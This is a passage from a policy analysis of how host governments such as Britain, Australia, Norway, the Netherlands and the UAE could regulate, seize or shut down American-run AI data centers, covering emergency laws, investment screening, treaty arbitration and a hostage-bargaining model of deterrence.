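Britain, Australia, Norway and the Netherlands host large American-run data centers or plan to. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a site near Narvik, in northern Norway, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips. That December, it signed a preliminary agreement for a campus in Sydney. Google and Microsoft run big cloud sites in the Netherlands. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, puts Britain's total data center capacity at about 2 gigawatts, so one cluster the size of Stargate UAE would increase that by half. The British government thinks the country will need around 6 gigawatts by 2030.

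### Four emergency laws

The speeds in this table are estimates, since no government is known to have used any of these laws on an AI cluster.

| | Britain: Civil Contingencies Act | Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Norway: Security Act | Netherlands: Goods Availability Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or national security | A security risk, or a serious incident at critical infrastructure | A "not insignificant" risk to national security interests | A risk that goods will be unavailable in an emergency |
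| Who decides | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if there is no time | The home affairs minister, with two others for direct intervention | The cabinet, formally the King in Council | The economic affairs minister |
| How fast | Hours | Hours in a serious incident, otherwise weeks | About a day | About a day |
| What the government may order | Almost anything, including requisition | Acts or omissions, and in a cyber incident direct intervention | Whatever is necessary to prevent the risky activity | Measures to keep goods available |
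| Compensation | Optional under the Act | Fair terms for any property taken | Constitutional right if the state takes property | Constitutional right if the state expropriates |
| Court review | Yes, including on human rights grounds | Yes, but by a narrower route after a serious incident | Yes, usually afterward | Yes, normally after an objection to the minister |

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers the widest powers of the four. Under *Part 2 Emergency powers*, emergency regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could do, with a few exceptions. They can allow the requisition or confiscation of property "with or without compensation", suspend other laws, and require people to perform particular tasks. A minister could therefore order a data center's technicians to keep working, but could not conscript them into the army.

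The difficulty for a minister is meeting the Act's definition of an emergency. War and terrorism qualify if they threaten serious damage to British security, even when they happen abroad. Other events must pose a serious threat to the environment or to human welfare, and the Act lists the harms to welfare that count, such as loss of life or the disruption of energy, money or communications. Computing is not on the list, though ministers could add it with the approval of both houses of Parliament. The emergency regulations must also be urgent, necessary and proportionate, and ministers are supposed to use an ordinary law instead if it would work without serious delay.

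The regulations also expire quickly. If a minister made them on March 1 and laid them before Parliament on March 2, they would lapse at the end of March 8 unless both houses had approved them, and at the end of March 30 in any case. The government could then make new ones. Getting a seized cluster ready for frontier training might take half a year, so a government using this Act would need about six consecutive sets of regulations before it could start training. A confiscation would probably outlast the regulations, however, because their lapse does not undo anything already done under them.

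The penalties for disobeying emergency regulations under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act are a weak deterrent to a foreign company, since the maximum prison sentence is three months. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes the emergency powers as a last resort, and the government did not use them even in the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Britain's cyber bill

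Britain's newer cyber security bill had not become law by late November 2026. The UK Parliament's record of the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that ministers introduced it in November 2025 and the House of Commons passed it in June 2026. The Commons was still voting on changes from the House of Lords on November 24, 2026, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). The security company NCC Group expected the bill to become law in early 2027 and take full effect by 2028–29, according to its *What the Cyber Security & Resilience Bill means for organisations today* (2026).

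The bill would bring data centers under the same rules as power and water companies, and let a minister order any of these companies to do or stop doing something. According to the UK Government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, the minister can give an order only if they think that an actual or threatened compromise of a network or information system puts national security at risk, and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The minister must normally consult the company and give Parliament a copy of the order, but can skip both steps on national security grounds. The company can ask a court to review the order.

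A company that disobeyed could pay up to £17 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever was higher. For an American cloud company with £50 billion in worldwide sales and a British subsidiary with sales of £500 million, the maximum would be £5 billion if the whole group's turnover counted, but £50 million if only the subsidiary's did. The government intends to count only the subsidiary's turnover by default, with rules for when to include the rest of the group.

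The government's example of when it might use this power is a hostile state hiding inside an essential service's computers. A minister could order the company to look for the hackers and remove them. The power would be much harder to use against an American cluster that was working as its owner intended, because nobody would have compromised it.

Ministers and members of Parliament have tried to widen the bill since then. According to *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026), the government proposed in August that ministers could order companies, including data center operators, to stop buying from a supplier the ministers considered a security risk, or to disable or remove its equipment. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly. The obvious models were the powers Britain had used to restrict Huawei in its 5G networks, but the new power,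 as described, would not be limited to Chinese suppliers. NCC Group expected the government to revise the proposal in the autumn.

In October the government proposed a clause on AI developers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith 2026), an opinion article hostile to the clause, argued that the bill could cover a foreign developer if a British energy company or data center used its model. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems and penalize it for refusing. These powers would give Britain some influence over how a model behaves, but would not let it operate the computers.

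A third proposal, set out in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, was to give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. Sobel's clause was not among the three amendments that went to a vote in the Commons in June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Lord Clement-Jones then made a similar proposal in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, as reported in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He was concerned with accidents and dangerous AI, but a government with such a power might be tempted to define "emergency" broadly in a political dispute.

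### Australia and its cyber specialists

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives government specialists an unusual power to access a company's computers and change them, but it may not cover every AI cluster. The June version of the Act (Australian Government, 2026) includes "critical data storage or processing" assets, which are mainly sites that serve Australian governments or hold important data for other critical infrastructure. A cluster in Sydney that only trained an American developer's models might not qualify. The minister could still bring it under the Act, because the *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (Australian Government, 2021) allows the minister to declare an asset critical in private.

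Australia's home affairs minister can order the owner or operator of a covered site to do or not do something if there is a risk of conduct "prejudicial to security". The minister must first try to negotiate, and ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, must have made an adverse assessment of the company. "Security" here mostly means protection from threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference, so ordinary disagreement with American foreign policy would be a poor basis for an order.

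The stronger powers apply only when a cyberattack damages critical infrastructure and threatens the country's stability, defense or security. The minister can then authorize officials to give the company detailed orders. If the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the attack, the prime minister and defense minister can agree to send in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Its specialists can alter or delete data, install software and disconnect machines. They are probably the only people in the four governments with both the legal authority and the training to work directly on a company's system.

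Amendments published in November 2024 extended the orders to the consequences of other incidents, such as floods or terrorist attacks, but the government can still intervene directly only in cyber incidents (Australian Government, 2024). Companies can challenge an intervention in court, but not under the statute normally used to review official decisions. The law firm Lander & Rogers expected ministers to use these powers carefully, partly because a lawful authorization involves a complicated technical and legal assessment when there is little time for one.

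### Norway's short, broad clause

Norway's Security Act, in force since 2019, has the most flexible trigger. Section 2-5 lets the cabinet make any decision necessary to prevent an activity that could pose a "not insignificant" risk to national security interests, even if the activity is legal under every other Norwegian law. The Act defines those interests to include defense, economic stability, and relations with other countries.

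In March 2021 the cabinet used this section to stop Rolls-Royce from selling Bergen Engines, a Norwegian maker of ship engines, to a Russian-controlled company. The companies had announced the deal at the start of February, less than two months earlier. Blocking a sale resembles a decision about investment, but the section's wording also covers activities already under way.

The section lets the government prevent activities, but it is a much weaker basis for taking over a cluster and running it. For that, Norway would have to rely on another law, such as its 1951 law on military requisitions, which applies in war or when war threatens. The Norwegian constitution guarantees full compensation if the state takes property for public use. A company merely ordered to stop one activity would have a weaker claim to compensation.

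### Nexperia

The Dutch Goods Availability Act dates from 1952, when European governments worried about shortages in another war. It allows the economic affairs minister to give companies orders so that important goods remain available in an emergency. The minister, Vincent Karremans, used it against Nexperia on September 30, 2025.

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, which often cost a few cents each. A modern car contains hundreds of them. The company has its headquarters in Nijmegen and its main European factories in Hamburg and Manchester. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, has owned it since 2019. Dutch officials feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, was moving technology and production capacity to China. American officials had also told the Dutch that summer that Zhang would probably have to be replaced before they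 would exempt Nexperia from export restrictions on Wingtech.

For a year, Karremans's order barred Nexperia from moving assets, replacing managers or making other important changes without his approval. He did not nationalize the company, and Wingtech still owned the shares. Production could continue as before.

The next day, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which handles disputes over how companies are run, went further and suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia executives. On October 7 it appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a custodian. The judges were concerned about a conflict of interest, including large orders that Nexperia had placed with another company Zhang controlled. By then the Dutch authorities had extensive legal control over Nexperia's headquarters without owning the company.

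The Chinese government responded on October 4, before the Dutch had announced their order, by banning Nexperia's Chinese factories and their subcontractors from exporting. About 70% of the chips Nexperia made in Europe, in Hamburg and Manchester, went to China for packaging, which turns a bare piece of silicon into a part that a factory can solder onto a circuit board. Those chips therefore depended on a plant in Dongguan over which the Dutch minister had no authority.

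Local managers in China told employees that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands. At the end of October, the Dutch headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese unit in Dongguan, saying it had not met its payment terms. The headquarters could now withhold wafers and Dongguan could withhold finished products from customers, but neither could run the old supply chain without the other.

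Carmakers had only a few weeks of stock. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen warned that it could run short. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping on October 30, China began to allow some exports for civilian use. On November 19 Karremans suspended his order after 50 days, calling the suspension a sign of goodwill.

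The court's separate measures kept Zhang from regaining control of Nexperia after the order was suspended. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into the company's management and kept him suspended. The two halves of the company remained in dispute, and in March China's commerce ministry accused the Dutch headquarters of disabling the work accounts of employees in China and warned of another chip shortage.

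The Dutch government could legally decide who ran the headquarters, but it did not control the supply chain, because a rival government held a stage of production that nobody could replace quickly. An AI cluster has the same weakness. A Dutch minister could lawfully take control of an American cluster near Groningen and still depend on the United States for administrator accounts, replacement parts and software updates.

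The case also offers some support for government intervention. If Karremans mainly wanted to stop assets from leaving Europe, he may have partly succeeded, because Zhang was still out of office months later. But he failed to achieve the Act's purpose of keeping goods available, because his order led to a shortage within days.

### British Steel

Six months earlier, Britain had shown how quickly a government can obtain a power it lacks. The steelworks at Scunthorpe, in eastern England, had the country's last two working blast furnaces. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was losing £700,000 a day and had stopped ordering enough coal and iron ore. Restarting a blast furnace that has gone cold can be extremely expensive or impossible, and the government had perhaps a few weeks to act before that happened.

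Ministers recalled Parliament from its Easter break for Saturday, April 12, 2025, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The King approved it that evening. The Act let the business secretary order a steel company to keep using its equipment. If the company refused, the business secretary could take over the equipment. Officials could enter the site by force if necessary. Managers who disobeyed could go to prison for up to two years, far longer than under the Civil Contingencies Act. The government could set up a compensation scheme later.

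The furnaces stayed lit. Jingye still owned the company, but officials arranged shipments of raw materials and the government paid the bills, which passed £200 million by the end of the year.

The cyber bill, by contrast, had already been in preparation for years by that Saturday. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, put its development at more than five years. The steel law moved faster mostly because it was urgent and the parties agreed on it. None of them wanted to be blamed for the end of British steelmaking, and the law was short and covered one industry. A gap in Britain's emergency laws is therefore weak protection for the owner of a foreign cluster, because Parliament might close it within a weekend if a large majority wanted to act against a data center.

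The power worked at Scunthorpe partly because the steelworks was easy to take over. The workers lived nearby, wanted to keep their jobs and already knew how to run the furnaces, and coal and iron ore were for sale on the world market. Parliament could pass a law about an AI cluster just as fast, but the law would not give the government the passwords held by American engineers.

### A quarrel over an American cluster

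Suppose an American developer has a 240-megawatt cluster in an allied country. A local company owns the building and supplies the power, and an American cloud company operates the chips from the United States. The American military begins using the developer's models to choose targets in a war that the ally opposes. A newspaper reports that some of this work runs on the ally's soil. The ally's government asks the cloud company to stop the work, and the company replies that it does not discuss its customers.

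The British government would struggle to find a law that let it close a cluster because it disapproved of an American war. Such disapproval is not an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act. A threat by the enemy to attack the cluster might be, because the war would then threaten serious damage in Britain. Ministers could then use emergency regulations to close the site within hours, but they would need Parliament's approval within a week and might also have to defend the regulations in court. The cyber bill's main power would not help, since the cluster is working as intended. The government would be more likely to pass a new law, as it did for British Steel.

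Australia would have even more trouble under its existing Act. Because there has been no incident, the Signals Directorate's specialists could not intervene. An ordinary direction would require ASIO to make an adverse assessment of an American company because it was working for the American military, Australia's closest security partner. ASIO seems very unlikely to do that unless someone had deceived the Australian government about the site.

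The Norwegian cabinet would have the easiest case to make. If Norway's enemies or neighbors blamed it for the bombing, the military work at the cluster would put its foreign relations, and perhaps its defense, at risk. The cabinet could forbid that work, or order the whole site to stop if it could not tell military jobs from others. The operator could sue, but the order would normally stay in force during the case.

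The Dutch Act would be poorly suited to this dispute, because it is meant to keep goods available and the government wants something to stop. It would fit better if the American company began removing its chips. A chip is a good, so the minister could try to forbid its removal, much as Karremans tried to keep Nexperia's assets in place. It is much less clear that computing time is a "good", so an order to keep the cluster running for Dutch customers could fail in court.

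As in the Gulf, an allied government would find it far easier to enforce an order to shut down a data center than an order to keep it running. If Washington had the accounts locked, the ally would control only one part of the operation, as the Dutch government did with Nexperia.

### What would hold an ally back

An ally that shut down the cluster would do very little harm to the American lead. If the developer had 12 gigawatts in total and its compute was growing fourfold a year, losing 240 megawatts would set it back about five days. An ally that threatened such a site to change American policy would risk a lot for little leverage.

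The American response could hurt much more. Washington could threaten the ally's trade, as it threatened Spain's over the bases, or restrict its access to future chips. All four countries also rely on the United States for intelligence and much of their defense. If the same cluster served local hospitals and banks, the government would also be cutting off its own voters. Other foreign companies would notice, and the owners might bring compensation claims.

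These consequences would probably deter a government that wanted a bargaining chip. They are less likely to deter one that only wanted to stay out of the war, as Spain's refusal to back down suggests. Such a government would achieve its aim as soon as the work stopped, whether the shutdown delayed the next American model by five days or five months.

An allied government that objects to military work in a data center on its territory might not need to issue an emergency order. The operator could move the work to Texas in an afternoon and truthfully tell the government that none of it was running in the country. Both the host government and the United States would have good reason to accept that. If the ally objected to a large training run instead, the operator could not so easily offer to move it.

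## Investment screening and protection against expropriation

A government can prevent some disputes over a data center by deciding who may own it. In investment screening, it reviews a foreign company's purchase or new project for security risks, and it can block the deal, attach conditions, or order a buyer to sell what it has already bought. Emergency powers let a government intervene in how a company or site operates, usually after trouble has started. The Dutch government used such a power on Nexperia six years after a Chinese company bought it, when it was too late to block the sale.

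### Britain's screening law

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the British government before acquiring more than 25% of a company active in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI and data infrastructure. Completing such a deal without approval is a criminal offense. Ministers can also call in other deals for review, including purchases of land and equipment, generally up to five years after completion.

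The UK screens harmless deals fairly quickly. BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026) reports that officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification as complete, after which the first review lasts up to 30 working days. In the year to March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications and called in 54 deals for a closer look. Ministers made nine final orders, which are binding decisions that impose conditions on a deal or stop it, and only one of the nine blocked a deal. American investors took part in 28% of accepted notifications and 23% of call-ins, so there is little sign that officials are especially suspicious of them.

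Britain plans to cover data centers more fully in its investment screening. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) would require buyers to notify the government when they acquire any company that operates data centers for others. Some companies asked for a minimum size, but the government refused because a small site can be critical and one buyer could acquire many of them. The change was still pending in September.

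Three of the nine orders involved data infrastructure, but no published British decision appears to concern an AI cluster. The closest case is in the Netherlands, which on May 25, 2026 stopped Kyndryl, an American IT company, from buying Solvinity, the cloud provider that hosts the Dutch digital identity system. So a close ally will block an American buyer, at least when the computers handle its citizens' logins. The Dutch government would have much less reason to object to a cluster that trains models for an American developer.

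Ministers can also undo a completed purchase, though slowly. A Chinese-backed company bought 80.2% of FTDI, a British chip designer, in December 2021. The government called in the deal for review in November 2023 and ordered a sale a year later. It approved a new buyer on July 1, 2026, about 20 months after the order. If the size of the largest AI data center keeps doubling every seven months, it would grow about sevenfold in that time. A forced sale also replaces only the owner, so the government would still need somebody to run the machines.

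### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised screening regulation took effect on July 16, 2026, but member states have until January 17, 2028, to update their laws. All 27 already screen foreign investment in some form. According to Barth, Kemp and Coleman (2026), the larger change is that buyers in a common list of sensitive sectors will need approval before closing a deal. The European Commission can propose conditions, which national governments must consider but do not have to adopt.

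The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the Screening of Foreign Investments in the Union* (2026) requires a state to screen purchases of digital infrastructure companies, such as data center operators, only if the state judges the particular company critical. The text mentions cloud providers as candidates. Finland might reasonably decide that a Finnish company whose only business was housing an American training cluster was not critical because it provided no essential service to Finns.

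The regulation also explains why governments should review a foreign investment before the investor gains control. Many risks arise as soon as the investor has control, and a government may be unable to reverse the damage later. This is especially true of model weights or sensitive data, which a new owner could copy in its first week.

### Projects built from scratch

Screening is weakest for new construction, which is how companies create most large AI clusters. The EU regulation does not require prior approval for "greenfield" projects, in which a foreign investor sets up a new facility instead of buying an existing business. Member states can choose to screen these projects. Barth and colleagues describe greenfield entry as the preferred route for non-EU investors who want to avoid reviews of acquisitions.

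That route may be narrowing. A Freshfields adviser told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July that the Netherlands and Germany were tightening their national rules on data center investment. In Britain, building a data center does not by itself require a company to notify the government, but ministers could call in its purchase or lease of the land for review.

A developer can also rent computing time from a local company instead of buying anything. The owner then stays the same, and there may be no investment to review. Under the EU text, however, a contract can give a foreign company real influence over a business, so renting nearly all of the local company's capacity might count as an investment.

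A project that escapes investment screening still needs permission to build and a connection to the grid. Ireland's energy regulator stopped new data center connections around Dublin in 2021 and resumed them only in December 2025, under demanding conditions. Refusing a connection can keep a cluster out as effectively as a security review, but the officials who decide are considering electricity and may never ask who will hold the administrator accounts.

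### What conditions can secure

Britain has already required an American technology company to keep equipment in the country. When IonQ bought Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing company, in September 2025, ministers allowed the deal on conditions set out in the UK Government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025). IonQ must host current and future generations of the hardware in Britain so that the government can have it tested, and must keep qualified staff and manufacturing capacity there.

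Other orders give the government more say in management. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) lists a government observer on a company's board, security vetting for directors, and a national security committee in a deal between Vodafone and an Emirati telecom group. Some companies need government consent before they appoint an operator or lease out part of a facility. At an AI cluster, the power to approve the operator would matter most, because the host government could use it to keep a company it trusts in control of the cluster.

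Suppose an American cloud company buys a British data center with 50,000 chips. The British government requires that two of the seven directors be British, that half the technical staff live in Britain, and that British universities be able to use 5,000 of the chips. Some years later, the US government orders the company to lock the site.

The British directors can object, but the other five can outvote them, and engineers in the United States can lock the accounts without a board vote. If they do, the universities lose access to their chips along with everyone else. Microsoft has given its European operations a board made up only of European nationals, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, but its parent company still has to obey American law. Ministers can fine the company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the conditions, but the fine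 would not restore access to the accounts.

The staffing condition is the most useful of the three, because people who know the site are still in Britain and could help restart it with new software. Restarting it might take weeks or months.

To keep control for longer, the government would have to decide in advance who holds the administrator accounts. It could require the company to put the universities' 5,000 chips on a separate network and give only vetted British staff the administrator accounts and encryption keys for it. Those chips could keep running after the lockout until they needed parts. An American buyer might accept this for a tenth of the site, but would probably abandon the purchase if Britain asked for the same control over all of it.

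### When a host takes the property

Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, an advisory from a law firm that handles investment disputes, points out that a data center campus tied to one grid connection generally can't move. The host country therefore has more leverage over the investor after the money is spent than when it was competing for the project. Investment treaties are meant to limit how the host can use that leverage.

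Expropriation occurs when a state takes an investor's property. It can be direct, as when soldiers occupy a data center, or indirect, as when officials cancel a permit and leave the owner with a building it can't use. In *Bear Creek Mining v. Peru*, the Peruvian government revoked the decree that had allowed a Canadian company's silver project after local protests. The tribunal treated this as an indirect expropriation, though the state had not taken over a mine.

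Treaties usually permit expropriation if the state acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process, and pays prompt and adequate compensation. A Gulf government that took an American-owned cluster in a crisis could easily cite national security as its purpose, but it would have more trouble explaining why it took the American site and not a local company's, or why it gave the owner no hearing. If it met all four conditions, including compensation, it could keep the cluster.

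A short shutdown may not count as expropriation, because tribunals generally look for a severe and lasting loss. If a host state cut a cluster's power for a month and then restored it, the owner might have a stronger claim for unfair treatment, which is a separate breach under most treaties. This limit on expropriation claims is a problem for an AI developer, because a month without its main training cluster could be the harm it feared.

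### Which hosts Americans can take to arbitration

An American company can bring a treaty claim only if the host country has agreed to let American investors sue it before an international tribunal. Only two of eight current or possible host countries have agreed to this.

| Host | Can American investors bring treaty claims? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Yes | Investment treaty in force since 2001 |
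| Oman | Yes | Free trade agreement in force since 2009 |
| UAE | No | No investment treaty with the United States |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No investment treaty with the United States |
| Britain | No | No investment treaty with the United States |
| Norway | No | No modern investment treaty with the United States |
| Australia | No | The 2005 trade agreement protects investment but leaves disputes to the two governments |
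| Canada | No longer | The right under the old NAFTA agreement ended in 2023 |

So Bahrain and Oman offer American investors a legal route that four close allies don't. The allies' courts make up for much of the difference. An American company would probably rather sue the Norwegian government in Oslo than depend on the courts of a Gulf monarchy. Governments wrote most investment treaties for places where investors distrusted local judges. The larger gap in protection is in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which have most of the Gulf's planned AI capacity but have neither an investment treaty with the United States nor courts that are likely to overrule the ruler.

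American investors can lose legal protections even in an allied country, as they have in Canada. Ontario halted offshore wind projects in 2011, although the American company Windstream already had a contract. Windstream brought a claim under NAFTA and won 25.2 million Canadian dollars in 2016. An American data center owner could not bring that kind of claim against Canada today.

Companies can sometimes gain protection under another country's investment treaty by investing through a subsidiary there. The UAE has a treaty with Britain, so an American developer might hold its Emirati investment through a British subsidiary. Quinn Emanuel warns that the company must set this up before a dispute is foreseeable, and that some treaties exclude subsidiaries with no real business. The same treaty would let an Emirati owner of an English data center bring a claim against Britain that an American owner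 could not.

Even a good treaty might give OpenAI little protection at Stargate UAE. G42 probably owns the chips, and an Emirati company can't bring a claim under a foreign treaty against its own government. OpenAI would have only its contract for computing time, which a tribunal might or might not treat as an investment. Amazon's data centers in Bahrain are closer to what the American treaty was written to protect, but Iran wrecked them. A host's duty to protect foreign property generally requires reasonable care and does not oblige it to compensate owners for all damage from enemy attacks.

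### National security exceptions

Many treaties excuse measures that a state takes for its essential security. The wording affects how closely a tribunal can review those measures. Oman's agreement with the United States covers measures a government "considers necessary", which leaves most of the judgment to that government. Bahrain's treaty refers only to "necessary" measures, so a tribunal would have more room to examine whether a measure was necessary.

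A host government that took over an AI cluster would almost certainly cite security, perhaps sincerely. Quinn Emanuel expects investors to have stronger claims when a state invokes security selectively or to help a local competitor. A government that closed every large data center during an invasion would have a much stronger defense than one that seized the American site and gave it to a national AI company. Huawei's case against Sweden, over its exclusion from the country's 5G network, will be an early test of security arguments about digital infrastructure. The case began in January 2022 and was still pending when Quinn Emanuel wrote.

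### Insurance and awards

Political risk insurance pays an owner if a government takes its property or stops it from moving money abroad. Some policies also cover war damage. Private insurers and public bodies such as the World Bank's guarantee agency sell it. It can pay sooner than a treaty claim, but policies often have a waiting period of six months to a year to establish that the loss will last. Insurers would also be unlikely to cover a $30 billion site in full, and they may argue about which policy applies, as they did over the aircraft stranded in Russia.

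Most states pay when they lose an arbitration. Quinn Emanuel cites a study by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center, which found that about 90% of damages awards with a known outcome ended in voluntary payment or a settlement. Collecting on the others can take many years. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman who won an award against Russia, spent about a decade looking for Russian property he could legally seize abroad and recovered only part of what he was owed.

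Rich and respectable governments can also be slow to compensate investors. Germany decided in 2011 to speed up its exit from nuclear power, and the Swedish company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion for two reactors it had to close early. Germany and Vattenfall settled in March 2021 for €1.425 billion, about a third of the claim. Vattenfall's loss was mainly financial, so the money was still useful ten years later.

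Tribunals usually award money rather than order a state to return the asset. If a host seized a cluster in 2028 and an unusually quick tribunal ruled in 2031, the award would go to whoever owned the building and chips, which might not be the developer. The developer would have needed replacement chips within weeks, and by 2031 its competitors would have had three years to use whatever lead they gained.

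## Hosted compute as a mutual hostage

A host may have more reason to fear retaliation from the other government than an arbitration award, which is little threat if it arrives three years late. If the UAE seized Stargate UAE, Washington could freeze Emirati property in the United States and stop the next shipment of chips. If Washington stopped the chips first, the Emirati government could switch off OpenAI's cluster. This is a mutual hostage, an arrangement in which each side holds something the other values and can punish a breach.

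### Hostages in bargaining theory

In bargaining theory, a hostage is something valuable that one party leaves under another's control to make a promise believable. A king who promised peace might send his daughter to live in his enemy's palace. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that where no court can award damages for a broken promise, hostages may be the only way for enemies to strike a bargain.

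A country can hold a hostage without taking possession of it. Schelling described the nuclear balance of his time as a total exchange of hostages, because the United States and the Soviet Union could each kill the other's people where they lived. OpenAI's cluster is a hostage in the older sense, because the chips are on Emirati soil. Washington can hold the UAE's access to next year's chips hostage without guarding anything. Schelling also mentions drug rings that reportedly employed only addicts, presumably because an addict who betrayed the ring would lose his supply. A host that wants every new generation of Nvidia chips would similarly risk losing its supply if it betrayed the United States.

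A hostage works badly if the holder can't tell how much the giver cares about it. Schelling's king, who offers his daughter as a hostage, may be unable to convince his enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her. Emirati officials know roughly what Stargate UAE costs, but they may not know what OpenAI runs there or how much an American president would mind losing the site.

Writers on Gulf data centers tend to describe this relationship in other terms. Brookings warns of "structural leverage" for hosts. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* expects "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on American technology to diversify its economies. Marks's *The Landlord Question* compares Saudi Arabia to a landlord whose tenants can't easily move. All three describe how one side could hurt the other, but not how large a threatened loss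 must be to prevent a breach.

### Why give a hostage at all

Giving a hostage can benefit the giver. Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) shows this with a supplier who must buy special equipment before knowing whether a customer will go through with an order. The book develops the argument from his 1983 article "Credible Commitments".

Suppose the equipment costs $10 and has no other use, and making the product costs another $30. The product is equally likely to turn out to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the customer. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, because half the orders will be canceled. If the customer puts up a $10 deposit that the supplier keeps after a cancellation, the supplier can break even at $40. The customer then cancels only 30% of the time and, even after losing some deposits, is $2 better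 off on the average order than with free cancellation.

The UAE's promised investment in American data centers is somewhat similar. Washington could freeze it, so it also serves as collateral, whatever the two governments intended.

Williamson also warns that the holder of a valuable hostage may provoke or invent a breach to keep it. A good hostage is therefore painful for its giver to lose but of little use to its holder. For example, a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage should send the "ugly" one, because the other court is less likely to want to keep her.

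Chips that nobody can use without OpenAI's credentials come close to this ideal. The Emirati government would be less tempted to seize them than to seize a working cluster, but OpenAI would still suffer if it lost them. If Core42 held the credentials, the government would be much more tempted to seize the chips.

A hostage that is useless to its holder works best only when its purpose is to show that the giver is sincere. When the hostage also has to cover the holder's losses, Williamson says it should be worth as much to the holder as the loss itself. If OpenAI lost the data center in Abu Dhabi, a frozen Emirati office building wouldn't replace the computing capacity it needs to train models. A right to take over computing time at an Emirati-financed data center in Texas would protect the company better. The published deals don't appear to include such a right.

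### What each side holds

| Holder | What it could take or withhold | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | The cluster, its power and its fiber | OpenAI, and the owners and lenders behind the site |
| UAE | Foreign staff | The employees and their families |
| United States | Future chips | G42 and Emirati government agencies |
| United States | Software updates, repairs and American-held accounts | Emirati users, but also OpenAI |
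| United States | Emirati property in America | Emirati state funds and private owners |
| United States | Military protection | Everyone living in the UAE |

The Emirati property could be worth a great deal. The July 2026 export rule in the Federal Register puts the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The rule doesn't explain the figure, which seems high for direct investment alone and may include other holdings or pledges.

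A shutdown could hurt a company without doing much harm to its government. If the UAE shut down the finished cluster, it would set OpenAI back about three weeks. Anthropic and Google might not fall back at all, and could pick up some of OpenAI's customers, so the American lead over China might hardly change. A president could sympathize with OpenAI and still decide that its loss didn't justify a confrontation with the UAE.

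The financial loss could fall on people with no say in the dispute. Quinn Emanuel lists pension funds, private lenders and bond investors among those paying for data centers worldwide. Investors like these in a seized site might press Washington to act, though some would probably prefer a quiet settlement that got their money back.

In the UAE, the company's interests and the state's are closer, because the president's brother controls G42. The UAE would also hurt itself by closing the cluster. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times. Those that came to rely on it would lose service, as would OpenAI's other customers.

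### When retaliation deters seizure

A simple model shows how large a threat has to be. Let *G* be the host's gain from seizing a cluster, *L* its loss if the home state retaliates, and *p* the chance of retaliation as the host's leaders see it. The threat should deter them when

*p* × *L* > *G*

Stargate UAE will reportedly cost $30 billion. The other figures here are illustrative. Suppose that seizing the cluster would be worth $6 billion to the Emirati government, or 20% of what the cluster cost, because the chips are hard to use without OpenAI. Suppose also that the UAE would lose $100 billion if Washington retaliated. Any chance of retaliation above 6% would then deter a seizure. But if the government thinks that holding the cluster will decide who leads in AI, and values that at $300 billion, even guaranteed retaliation would not deter it.

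| Host's gain | Loss under retaliation | Chance of retaliation needed |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $100 billion | 6% |
| $6 billion | $10 billion | 60% |
| $12 billion | $100 billion | 12% |
| $300 billion | $100 billion | No chance is high enough |

The $10 billion loss reflects the difference between freezing property and confiscating it. If Washington froze $100 billion of Emirati shares and returned them two years later, the UAE would lose the use of them for that time and perhaps some of their value, but not the full $100 billion. At a $10 billion loss, the UAE would need to expect at least a 60% chance of retaliation.

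The $12 billion gain accounts for uncertainty about how important the cluster is. If Emirati leaders thought there was a 2% chance that it was worth $300 billion and a 98% chance that it was worth $6 billion, its expected value would be about $12 billion. The small chance of a decisive advantage would therefore double the threat needed to deter them.

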